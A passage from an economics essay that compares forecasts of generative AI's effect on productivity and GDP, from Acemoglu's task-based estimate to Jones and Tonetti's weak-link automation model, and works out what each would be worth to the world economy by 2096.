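These estimates rely on workers' reports of how much time they save. Taken at face value, the time already saved would have raised TFP by about 1.2%. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP has grown 0.2 percentage points a year faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022, which adds up to about 0.7%. Even if AI caused all of that pickup, it would be only a little over half the gain that workers' reports imply. It would still roughly equal the total gain Acemoglu forecasts for the decade, with most of the decade left. But the pickup may have other causes,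 so the national data do not yet refute his forecast.

Estimates from the transcripts of AI conversations are much higher. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's result with the Economic Index of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The transcripts suggest that Claude raises productivity about fivefold on the tasks people give it, far more than field trials have found. But people choose tasks that suit the tool, and a transcript does not show how long they spend checking the answer or fitting it into their work. Field trials include at least some of that time, so they are the better basis for a forecast.

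### Projections that run to 2060 and 2075

Few economists have used the method to forecast more than ten years ahead. Alexander Arnon did so for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that analyses fiscal policy. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), he estimated that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

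Arnon started from the same task ratings as Acemoglu but put the exposed share of GDP at 40%, a different figure from Acemoglu's mostly because the two economists read one score differently. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five bands and given each band a score, with 0.5 for tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the work, and he left those tasks out because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon used the band's definition and counted them at 70%.

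He kept Acemoglu's 23% for the share of tasks where AI is profitable, which means AI could affect just under 10% of GDP. He expected this share of GDP to grow to 15% over two decades, and the average saving in labour cost to grow from 25% to 40%. He also multiplied the result by an adoption rate, based on how workplaces took up PCs, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Between 40% and 50% of workers used each of these by the end of its first decade, and adoption slowed sharply after that. He therefore projected that AI's contribution to annual TFP growth would climb from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in the early 2030s, then fade.

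In Arnon's forecast, AI still adds a little under 0.04 percentage points to annual growth after adoption is complete, because industries that use AI heavily, such as software, tend to have faster productivity growth of their own, and Arnon expects them to become a larger part of the economy. In the OECD economists' model, industries with slow productivity growth take up a larger share of GDP instead, which lowers overall growth. The difference is small in any one year, but it determines whether AI still affects growth once firms have adopted it.

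Arnon's adoption curve may be too slow. By early 2026, 43% of US workers said they used AI on the job, a share that earlier technologies took about ten years to reach, though most used it for only a small part of their work. His inputs also stop improving after a few decades, and the 23% is the computer vision figure that Aghion and Bunel criticised. Adding tasks that AI can do less than half of raises the gain by 2075 only from 3.7% to 4.4%.

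In the central case of *The economic impact of AI*, by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade. The baseline in the firm's *AI macroeconomic impact modelling* assumes that by 2040 firms in most advanced economies will use AI in 80% of its possible applications. In the Breakthrough scenario, with faster adoption and larger gains, the G7's output is 8% higher by 2060. In the Disappointment scenario, where AI falls short of what financial markets have priced in, it is 4% lower.

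Those percentages compare each scenario with a baseline that already includes AI. If AI adds about 3.5% to output in the baseline, output is roughly 12% higher in the Breakthrough scenario than it would be without AI, and about the same in the Disappointment scenario. Oxford Economics has not published enough of the baseline to make these estimates more exact.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

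In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a fuller version of the method, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Charles Jones and four other economists set out three scenarios for the US economy without assigning probabilities to them. All three start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for about 10% of the work within those tasks.

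| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
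| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows, combined with labour's 60% share of income, are the inputs to the task formula. A 35% gain in productivity cuts the labour cost of a task by 26%, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the economy's work, and the approximate TFP gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57. In the extreme scenario, each of the three AI inputs is 2.5 to 3 times its value in the modest scenario, so the TFP gain is about twenty times as large.

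GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable and firms acquire more of it. In the modest scenario, the capital stock ends up 2.3% larger. Capital earns 40% of income, so the extra capital adds about 0.9 points to a TFP gain of 0.7%, for a total of 1.6%. In the substantial scenario, extra capital accounts for well over half of the GDP gain. As with computers, somebody has to pay for that capital, so part of the GDP gain is a return on investment that could have gone elsewhere.

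Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, depending on the scenario. GDP without AI would be about $33.5 trillion, so AI adds roughly $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion that year. In the growth accounts, fifty years of computing left US output 34% higher than it would have been. In the extreme scenario, AI raises output by about the same proportion by 2030.

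Anthropic compares the modest scenario, a gain of 1.6%, to the internet. The comparison is loose, because the increase in IT's contribution to growth between 1995 and 2000 raised US output by about 4.5% in five years, though the internet was only part of that boom. Anthropic describes the substantial scenario, a gain of 8.3% by 2030, as bigger than the internet or the railroad, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* compares it to the internet and electricity arriving at once. That growth would be very fast, but electricity and railroads kept raising output for decades.

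Korinek and colleagues tested two of the less certain settings: how easily firms can get more capital, and how quickly pay falls in the office and professional jobs that AI affects. In the main results, the supply of capital grows 3% when the cost of renting it rises 1%. If it grows only 1%, the GDP gain falls from 8.3% to 6.4% in the substantial scenario and from 32.4% to 21.3% in the extreme one, and the average wage falls below what it would be without AI in both. If firms can get all the capital they want at an unchanged price, the GDP gains are 10.0% and 43.3%. If pay adjusts very slowly, more of the affected workers lose their jobs, and the GDP gains are 7.7% and 29.2%.

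These changes are small compared with the differences between the scenarios, which come from assumptions about how capable AI will be in 2030 and how much people will use it. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's data cannot show which path the economy is on. A survey in the same paper found that the typical American's expectations imply a gain of 8.6%, near the substantial scenario. But that figure reflects only opinion, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it.

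Anthropic sells AI and gains if people expect it to be powerful. Anyone can check the arithmetic and change the inputs, so the company's interest matters most in the choice of scenarios. Presenting an 8.3% gain as the middle of three scenarios makes it look like the likely one, although the evidence for 2026 is closer to the modest scenario. The estimate of how many tasks AI affects also comes from Claude usage, though the economists call it conservative because it ignores tasks that people rarely use Claude for. Anthropic reports that some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

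### What the forecasts are worth in dollars

To compare these forecasts with the $100 trillion, I assume the whole world gains as much in proportion as the United States (or, for Breakthrough, the G7). Each gain builds up evenly until its target date and then stays at that level until 2096, with the same 2.5% baseline growth and 5% discount rate as before. For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, the GDP gain is 1.5 times the TFP gain, the usual allowance for the extra capital that follows. Arnon's path continues after 2075 with his lasting boost of 0.04 percentage points a year.

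| Forecast, applied to the world | Rise in output | Present value to 2096 | Extra output in 2096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.0% in ten years | $37 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% by 2030 | $65 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Arnon | 3.7% by 2075 | $103 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Oxford Economics, central case | 3.5% in ten years | $131 trillion | $25 trillion |
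| Oxford Economics, Breakthrough | about 12% by 2060 | $310 trillion | $85 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% by 2030 | $340 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 10.3% in ten years | $385 trillion | $74 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32.4% by 2030 | $1,330 trillion | $234 trillion |

Every forecast passes $100 trillion if the gains are added up without discounting. Acemoglu's, the most pessimistic, adds about $240 trillion over the 70 years. If the target is a present value, it falls in the middle of the range, and Arnon's projection meets it almost exactly. If it is a yearly gain by 2096, output would have to rise 14%, and only the extreme scenario reaches that. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%, which would be worth about $50 trillion a year by 2096. That is one of the few task-based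 estimates for the whole world.

The table probably overstates AI's gains, because poorer countries are likely to gain less. Oxford Economics expects considerably smaller gains in countries with weak digital connections, such as India. IMF economists who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe found gains of about 1% over five years, and even less in its poorer countries. For the United States alone, only the extreme scenario has a present value above $100 trillion (about $300 trillion). The next largest, Aghion and Bunel's, is worth about $85 trillion.

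Holding the gain constant after the target date is also a strong assumption, and the paper does not support it for the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Korinek and colleagues ended their scenarios at 2030 largely because their model has no robots and so cannot represent the automation of physical work.

### Fixed tasks, no new products, no faster research

The formula covers one wave of adoption. It applies a saving to some of today's tasks and stops when firms have made the change. Computing's record is different because the machines kept improving. Offices that computerised their ledgers in the 1960s got cheaper and faster machines every few years, and later used them for work that no 1960s job description mentioned. Jones and Tonetti find that the gain from automation comes mainly from such improvement after machines take over a task. A 1965 forecast of the savings from that year's computers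 on that year's tasks would have missed most of the later gains.

Economists can allow for this by raising the inputs over time, as Arnon does and as Korinek and colleagues do, but nobody knows what values to use for 2060. Arnon's 3.7% is best read as the gain from roughly the AI he could see in 2025, spread through the economy over fifty years. Four gains of that size before 2096 would raise output by about 16%, enough for $100 trillion a year.

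These forecasts also leave out new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues cite research showing that the United States gained roughly as many new tasks as it automated between 1947 and 1987, and about half as many from 1987 to 2017. Their model includes new tasks, but only to work out how much income goes to workers. In the model, a new task costs as much per unit as the old ones, so it adds nothing to output.

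The formula also counts only AI's savings in making existing products. Arnon leaves out quality changes and new products, among other things. These omissions may already matter, because executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues attributed their gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. If they are right, a forecast based on cost savings misses most of firms' gains, though some of those gains may be sales taken from competitors. Acemoglu points to a possible error in the opposite direction, since some new uses of AI could add to GDP but have negative social value.

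The largest omission may be research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels. According to the critique, making research more capital-intensive could double productivity growth. The task formula treats AI like the light bulb, which raised productivity only until everyone had one. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive.

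Aghion and Bunel accept the point and for that reason call their own estimate a lower bound, though they warn that weak competition among AI suppliers could hold the gains down. They also note a practical limit, since AI can propose millions of new materials but somebody still has to make and test them. *How GenAI will change the world economy*, by Oxford Economics, was sceptical of a permanent rise in productivity growth and expected most of the gain to come from automating tasks.

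Korinek and colleagues did include research and found that it hardly mattered by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Their model gives research the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI speeds up discovery only by making the economy richer, and the benefits take decades to build up. They say the result is probably a lower bound, because they left out the possibility that research on AI produces better AI. Several reviewers also thought the model might understate the effect.

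Korinek's own work shows how much this one assumption matters. In 2023 he, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI would raise productivity by 18% over ten years, assuming it made all cognitive workers 30% more productive. They then added one percentage point a year of lasting growth from faster innovation. In the 2026 model, the extra growth in ideas is 0.35 points a year in the extreme scenario and 0.02 in the modest one. By 2096, an extra point a year would double world output relative to the baseline, while 0.02 points would raise it by about 1.4%. Data on how long tasks take cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

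## How bottlenecks limited computing's effect on growth and may limit AI's

A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive. Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computer performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. The 34% that the growth accounts attribute to fifty years of computing is very small by comparison.

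Jones attributes the gap to the work that computers leave to people. A computer can invert a matrix, a calculation behind many statistical estimates, almost instantly. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and that takes about as long as it did in 1970. Once calculation takes almost no time, speeding it up further saves very little, because the total time depends mostly on the work people do.

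### Weak links

Economists call tasks that are essential but hard to improve weak links. The idea owes much to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and leaked. Excellent engines and computers couldn't make up for a bad seal. In 1993 Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the same principle. In the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) said that weak links hold back an economy's growth however good it gets at everything else.

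How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about 10σ% more of it relative to the other. The share of spending that goes to the cheaper input rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. When σ is below one, no amount of the cheaper input can replace the other.

Suppose a job consists of calculation and judgement, which matter equally, and that both start at 1:

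output = (½ × calculation^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × judgement^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Now let calculation improve 100 million times while judgement stays the same.

| σ | Output after the improvement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 million times as high |
| 1 (where the formula becomes a square root) | 10,000 times as high |
| 0.5 | 2 times as high |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times as high |

Only the last two rows resemble the history of computing. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the most detailed attempt to apply weak links to AI, uses a σ of 0.3. Its main evidence is research on how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of many such studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates should be higher than σ, because firms can also hand whole tasks to machines, which makes substituting machines for workers easier than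 substituting one task for another.

They also point to computers' share of income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere. Households likewise spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers and software, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. When σ is below one, something that gets cheaper should earn a smaller share of income. But the share can still rise, as it did in the 1990s, because machines also earn more when they take over new tasks. We therefore can't judge from the share of income alone how much the weak links limit growth.

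Scarce tasks tend to pay more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to weak links, because radiologists do much more than read scans.

### The value of unlimited productivity in some tasks

Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the output formula shrinks towards zero as its output grows. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks makes up the same fraction of the sum as its share of income. If the automated tasks earn a share *s*, the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its former size, and so

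new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is one and unlimited free software raises output by 2%. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 0.9%. In a larger case, AI takes over all cognitive work, which the paper puts at half of labour's two-thirds of income, so *s* is one-third. Output then rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 19% if it is 0.3 (the paper gives 18%). Conversable Economist quotes a harsher example from an article by Jones, in which replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by only 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

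Task-by-task forecasts such as Acemoglu's keep each task's share of the economy fixed, which works for small cost savings. When the savings are large, a task's share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so each further improvement is worth less.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, which assumes that the people and machines AI replaces do nothing else. In a lasting change, many would move into the remaining work. If a third of all inputs were freed and moved there, the other tasks would have 1.5 times as many inputs, and total output would be multiplied by a further 1.5. The exponent in the formula would then be 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The table shows the results of both assumptions for tasks that earn a third of income.

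| Productivity of the automated tasks | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 14% | 22% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 times | 19% | 56% | 43% | 68% |
| 100 times | 19% | 74% | 49% | 104% |
| Unlimited | 19% | 78% | 50% | 125% |

Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one adds little in any column. Letting people move matters far more, at least when σ is low. The last rows of the "everybody moves" columns are upper limits, because a displaced accountant is unlikely to become as good an electrician as those already in the trade. Still, over decades the true gain should be closer to those limits than to the "nobody moves" figures.

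Computing's record fits this reading. At a σ of 0.3, if no workers had moved to other tasks, computers would have had to take over tasks worth half of all income to raise output by 34%. The bookkeeping, typing and filing they replaced were worth far less than that. If all the displaced workers had moved, tasks worth about 19% of income would have been enough. The comparison is rough because the 34% also includes the effect of buying more computers.

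Weak links do not rule out the $100 trillion either. Adding that much a year by 2096 requires world output 14% above the baseline. If AI took over all cognitive work, it could raise output by 19%, or $137 trillion, even if σ is 0.3 and no workers move to other jobs. If it only perfected software, the gain would be about $6 trillion a year. The gain depends mostly on how many kinds of work AI takes over, and much less on how good it becomes at the work it already does.

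### Where growth since 1950 came from

To find out how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which a fixed list of tasks goes into everything an industry produces. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Since a firm switches when the two cost the same, the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving much faster than people do. In the model,

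TFP growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

Baseline growth consists of people getting better at their tasks, plus every other source of productivity, such as higher-quality products.

Official statistics don't record how many tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti made what they call a "heroic measurement" using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. They asked it to list, for each industry, 100 to 150 tasks that had been essential since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do by hand. Then they had it estimate, for one year in each decade, what fraction of each task machines had taken over, and averaged the answers.

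By this measure, US private businesses had automated about a third of their tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing, and over 4% in computer manufacturing.

Automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes each hour of work more valuable. In the model, this gain equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4 percentage points a year. Labour's effective productivity grew by only 2.3% a year, so subtracting the gain leaves baseline growth of −0.1%. Machines must then have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people to account for TFP growth of 1.2% a year, because 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1 is about 1.2.

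The calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate have at least average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If labour costs on newly automated tasks were well above average, machines improved even faster than 3.6 points.

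They then worked out what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Machines would have become so cheap at those tasks that their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage points a year lower than its actual 1.2%, a loss of 87% based on unrounded figures. In the industries where they assumed automation stopped in 1987, the loss is 57% in motor vehicles, about half in retail and software, and 20% in computer manufacturing.

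The 87% covers every kind of machine, from combine harvesters to spreadsheets, so it is not an estimate of computing's share of growth. It also rests on the doubtful assumption that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace even if nobody could put them to new uses. If the measurements are right, the exercise shows that an economy gains little from continually improving machines that do a fixed set of jobs.

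### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research, so automation speeds up further automation.

In one simulation, AI continues the past pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster, the rate for computer manufacturing. Each simulation has three versions with different end points. The baseline assumes that people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The second version assumes that machines eventually do everything, and the third that they can never do 3% of tasks.

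| AI continues the past pattern | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Income above a steady 2% trend | 3% | 13% | 35% |
| Same gain applied to world output that year | $7 trillion | $56 trillion | $280 trillion |

The table dates the 13% gain to 2075, although the paper's text gives 2060, because the paper's growth rates produce a gain of only about 6% by 2060 and 13% by 2075. Jones also used 2050 and 2075 for the first two dates in a May talk, according to Recall's *"A.I. and Our Economic Future," Professor Chad Jones* (2026), a machine-written summary. The May slides have slightly higher numbers, with incomes 4%, 15% and 38% above trend.

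The dollar figures assume that the world gains in the same proportion as the United States and that world output would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year. On that path, the yearly gain passes $100 trillion around 2084, and the gains to 2096 have a present value of roughly $240 trillion at a 5% discount rate. Nearly all of the gains come late, and in 2050 the path would still be hard to distinguish statistically from the trend. The three end points also give almost identical results for the next 75 years, so economists won't be able to tell from growth in those decades whether people will always have work that machines can't do.

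This simulation probably understates what AI is worth, because the 2% trend already includes the benefits of continued automation. If AI now keeps growth at 2%, as computers may have done before it, income without AI would fall below the trend. The gains in the table include only growth above the trend, so they are most comparable to the narrowest estimate for computing, which included only the extra growth of 1995 to 2005.

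If machines everywhere improve as computers did, the same model produces growth of 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, when incomes are 2.4 times the trend. Incomes reach 7.4 times the trend by 2050 and become infinite before 2060, meaning the model breaks down. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

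This case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, more than twice the trend. The US economy has grown much more slowly since then, so the simulation describes a path that could start later, and its dates would shift later by the same amount. If it began in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s, but the extra output would still pass $100 trillion a year around 2040.

The simulations differ so much because the feedback between output and ideas is stronger in one than in the other. In both, 1% more output funds research that eventually produces only about a third of a percent more ideas, since new ideas get harder to find. A 1% increase in ideas then raises output by about 2.8% if AI continues the past pattern, and by 6.1% if machines improve as computers did. Multiplying the two steps gives a feedback strength of about 0.95 in the slow case and about 2 in the fast one. Growth explodes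 in the fast case because a strength above one makes each round of feedback larger than the last. In the slow case the rounds shrink and growth settles at a steady rate, though in this model that rate is 19% a year and the economy takes centuries to approach it.

At 0.95, the slow case is close to the threshold for explosive growth. A small change in the disputed inputs can turn a gradual speed-up into an eventual explosion, or remove most of the speed-up.

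### How firm the numbers are

Jones and Tonetti have used several values for σ. Their January slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) use 0.5. The March paper uses 0.3, and the blog Bayesian Investor reports that a later version uses 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the loop has a strength of 1.40, so growth eventually explodes even if AI only continues the past pattern. Incomes in that version are 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. The 2060 gain is about three times what the March paper's growth rates imply.

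The estimate of automation's past contribution also depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced TFP growth by 57%. If σ is 0.5, the reduction is 134%, so productivity would have fallen. According to Balsinde, a February talk on *Past Automation and Future AI* put automation's share of past growth at around half. It is fair to conclude that automation accounted for a large part of growth, but the 87% estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

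The automation rate matters even more. If ChatGPT overestimated it by a factor of two, baseline growth could have been as high as 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth. Machines might then have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The March paper gives no freeze result for that case, but multiplying 0.1 by machines' 42% share of income suggests the loss could have been as small as 0.04 points a year. Both 0.1 and 0.04 are lower limits, so automation might still have mattered, but the data would no longer show it.

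An error of that size is possible because the estimates depend on how a language model judged thousands of combinations of task and year, and it is not obvious what fraction of a task such as "management" is automated. Jones and Tonetti also used Google's Gemini as a check, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors but not a bias that every run shares, such as a tendency to call a task automated once a machine exists for it. Historians could test the method by examining one industry in detail.

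The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat new activities as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor with satellite navigation is a new way to till the soil. In their framework, adding a task could even lower output by creating another weak link. A fixed list is an awkward fit for computing, which brought search engines and video games as well as cheaper bookkeeping.

### Faster automation

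Other critics accept the arithmetic but think history is a poor guide to AI. Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little about the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago.

In the model, research improves machines at all tasks together. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, because they can make the most money there. But firms had the same incentive after 1950, and the measured automation rate already includes their response. The objection is convincing only if there is reason to think that AI will make hard-to-automate tasks easier to automate than they were before.

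Coey's point about research is stronger. The rule that ideas get harder to find is based on data from before modern AI, and AI could help scientists search the literature and choose better experiments. If 1% more output eventually produced 0.5% more ideas, instead of the third of a percent that Jones and Tonetti use, the strength of the loop in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey also notes that the model has only one kind of idea, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up research on AI itself.

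Coey would also add "digital workers", AI systems that firms could build in any number, to ease the shortage of human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task once they are cheap enough, so digital workers would change the results mainly by taking over tasks sooner. Another suggestion is that people and AI will do the hard tasks together. The model does not allow this, because a better computer never makes anyone better at the tasks people still do. If AI helped teachers and nurses improve by 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, growth would be higher even if machines replaced none of them.

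The blog Bayesian Investor expects world-changing automation much sooner, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. It expects this around 2030, while the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs are needed for growth.

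The blog's evidence is a chart by the research group METR, which shows a steady increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The blog argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that the data behind the model end too early to show the effect. Those data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they do contain almost nothing about generative AI. But METR's chart covers work on a computer, so extending it to wiring and nursing is a guess. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the 2005 robot-car race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

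Bayesian Investor also claims that σ will stop mattering once machines can do all human work. That would be true if every input were then easy to expand. But Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and if energy is essential, the weak-link formula applies to it as it did to labour. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. Machines that replace all workers could raise output enormously, but power plants and copper could still limit it.

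When someone at the May talk said that the model didn't match experiments at Google DeepMind, Jones agreed that he might have made the effect of weak links too strong, according to Recall. Although change is slow in his simulation, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Checking what AI produces

AI might also create weak links that computers did not. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that computers mostly made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information, and that their users could trust the results. A spreadsheet may contain a wrong number that somebody typed in, but it doesn't make up its calculations. AI writes the report or program itself, and its mistakes can look right, so someone who knows the subject must check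 the work. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax".

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a court filing, six of them on research and drafting. If AI does those six hours of work instantly, the lawyer can produce 2.5 times as many filings. If checking the draft takes two hours, the figure drops to 1.7, and if checking takes six, the lawyer gains nothing. Faster drafting wouldn't help in any of these cases.

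Frey's evidence comes mainly from two field studies. In a customer support centre, where answers are standardised and easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with large gains for novices and little benefit for the most experienced workers. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, largely because they had to write prompts, wait, review and correct. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now. In early 2026, US workers reported that AI cut the time they spent on tasks where they used it by almost 30%, which should already account for most of the time they spent checking its output.

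Frey also describes an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court in 2026. The motion contained citations that AI had made up, which the opposing lawyers caught. The example partly weakens the argument, because a program can quickly check whether a cited case exists. Checking that a legal argument is sound is much harder to automate, and a court will still hold a person responsible for it. The verification tax therefore depends on the work, and is small for code with good automatic tests but large for a diagnosis or a merger agreement.

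The contrast with computing is also less sharp than Frey makes it. People always had to decide what to calculate and whether the answer made sense, which is Jones's point about matrices. AI increases the amount of material that needs such judgement, since a firm can now produce a thousand drafts for every one an expert has time to read. Frey expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to take years to set rules for this. He fears that in the meantime firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, and will later have too few people with the experience to check them.

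## The case for explosive growth and the conditions it needs

Weak links slow growth because people are scarce. A firm can order more computers but not more experts with time to check what the computers produce. If AI systems could do everything people do, firms could add workers the way they now add machines. Some economists and AI researchers conclude that world output could then grow by around 30% a year, about ten times as fast as now, doubling every two to three years.

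Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models behind the case for explosive growth. If AI does the work of production, capital can "self-replicate", because machines make more machines without more people. If AI does research, capital can "self-improve". They conclude from the literature that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. The two effects reinforce each other, since better machines raise output and higher output pays for more research.

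### Machines in place of workers

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained the first effect with laptops in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most would raise world output. After ten billion laptops, another billion would make little difference, because there are too few people to use them. But if we could also build AI systems that do anything a person can do with a laptop, we would no longer run out of users.

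The Solow model, the standard textbook model of growth, expresses the same point in an equation:

output = A × K^*a* × L^(1−*a*)

K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers, A is TFP, and *a* is capital's share of income, usually about one-third. Doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%. When machines take over work that people did, *a* rises. In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate, so with a constant workforce

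growth in output per worker = TFP growth ÷ (1 − *a*)

The table uses TFP growth of 1.2% a year, the US average since 1950 in Jones and Tonetti's data.

| Capital's share of income | Extra output from doubling capital | Long-run growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 26% | 1.8% a year |
| Two-thirds | 59% | 3.6% a year |
| 90% | 87% | 12% a year |
| 100% | 100% | rises without limit |

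This equation has an elasticity of substitution of one, which is more favorable to growth than the 0.3 to 0.7 that researchers find for machines and workers. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people would limit growth much more.

In the last row, diminishing returns have disappeared and growth depends on investment:

growth = investment rate × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

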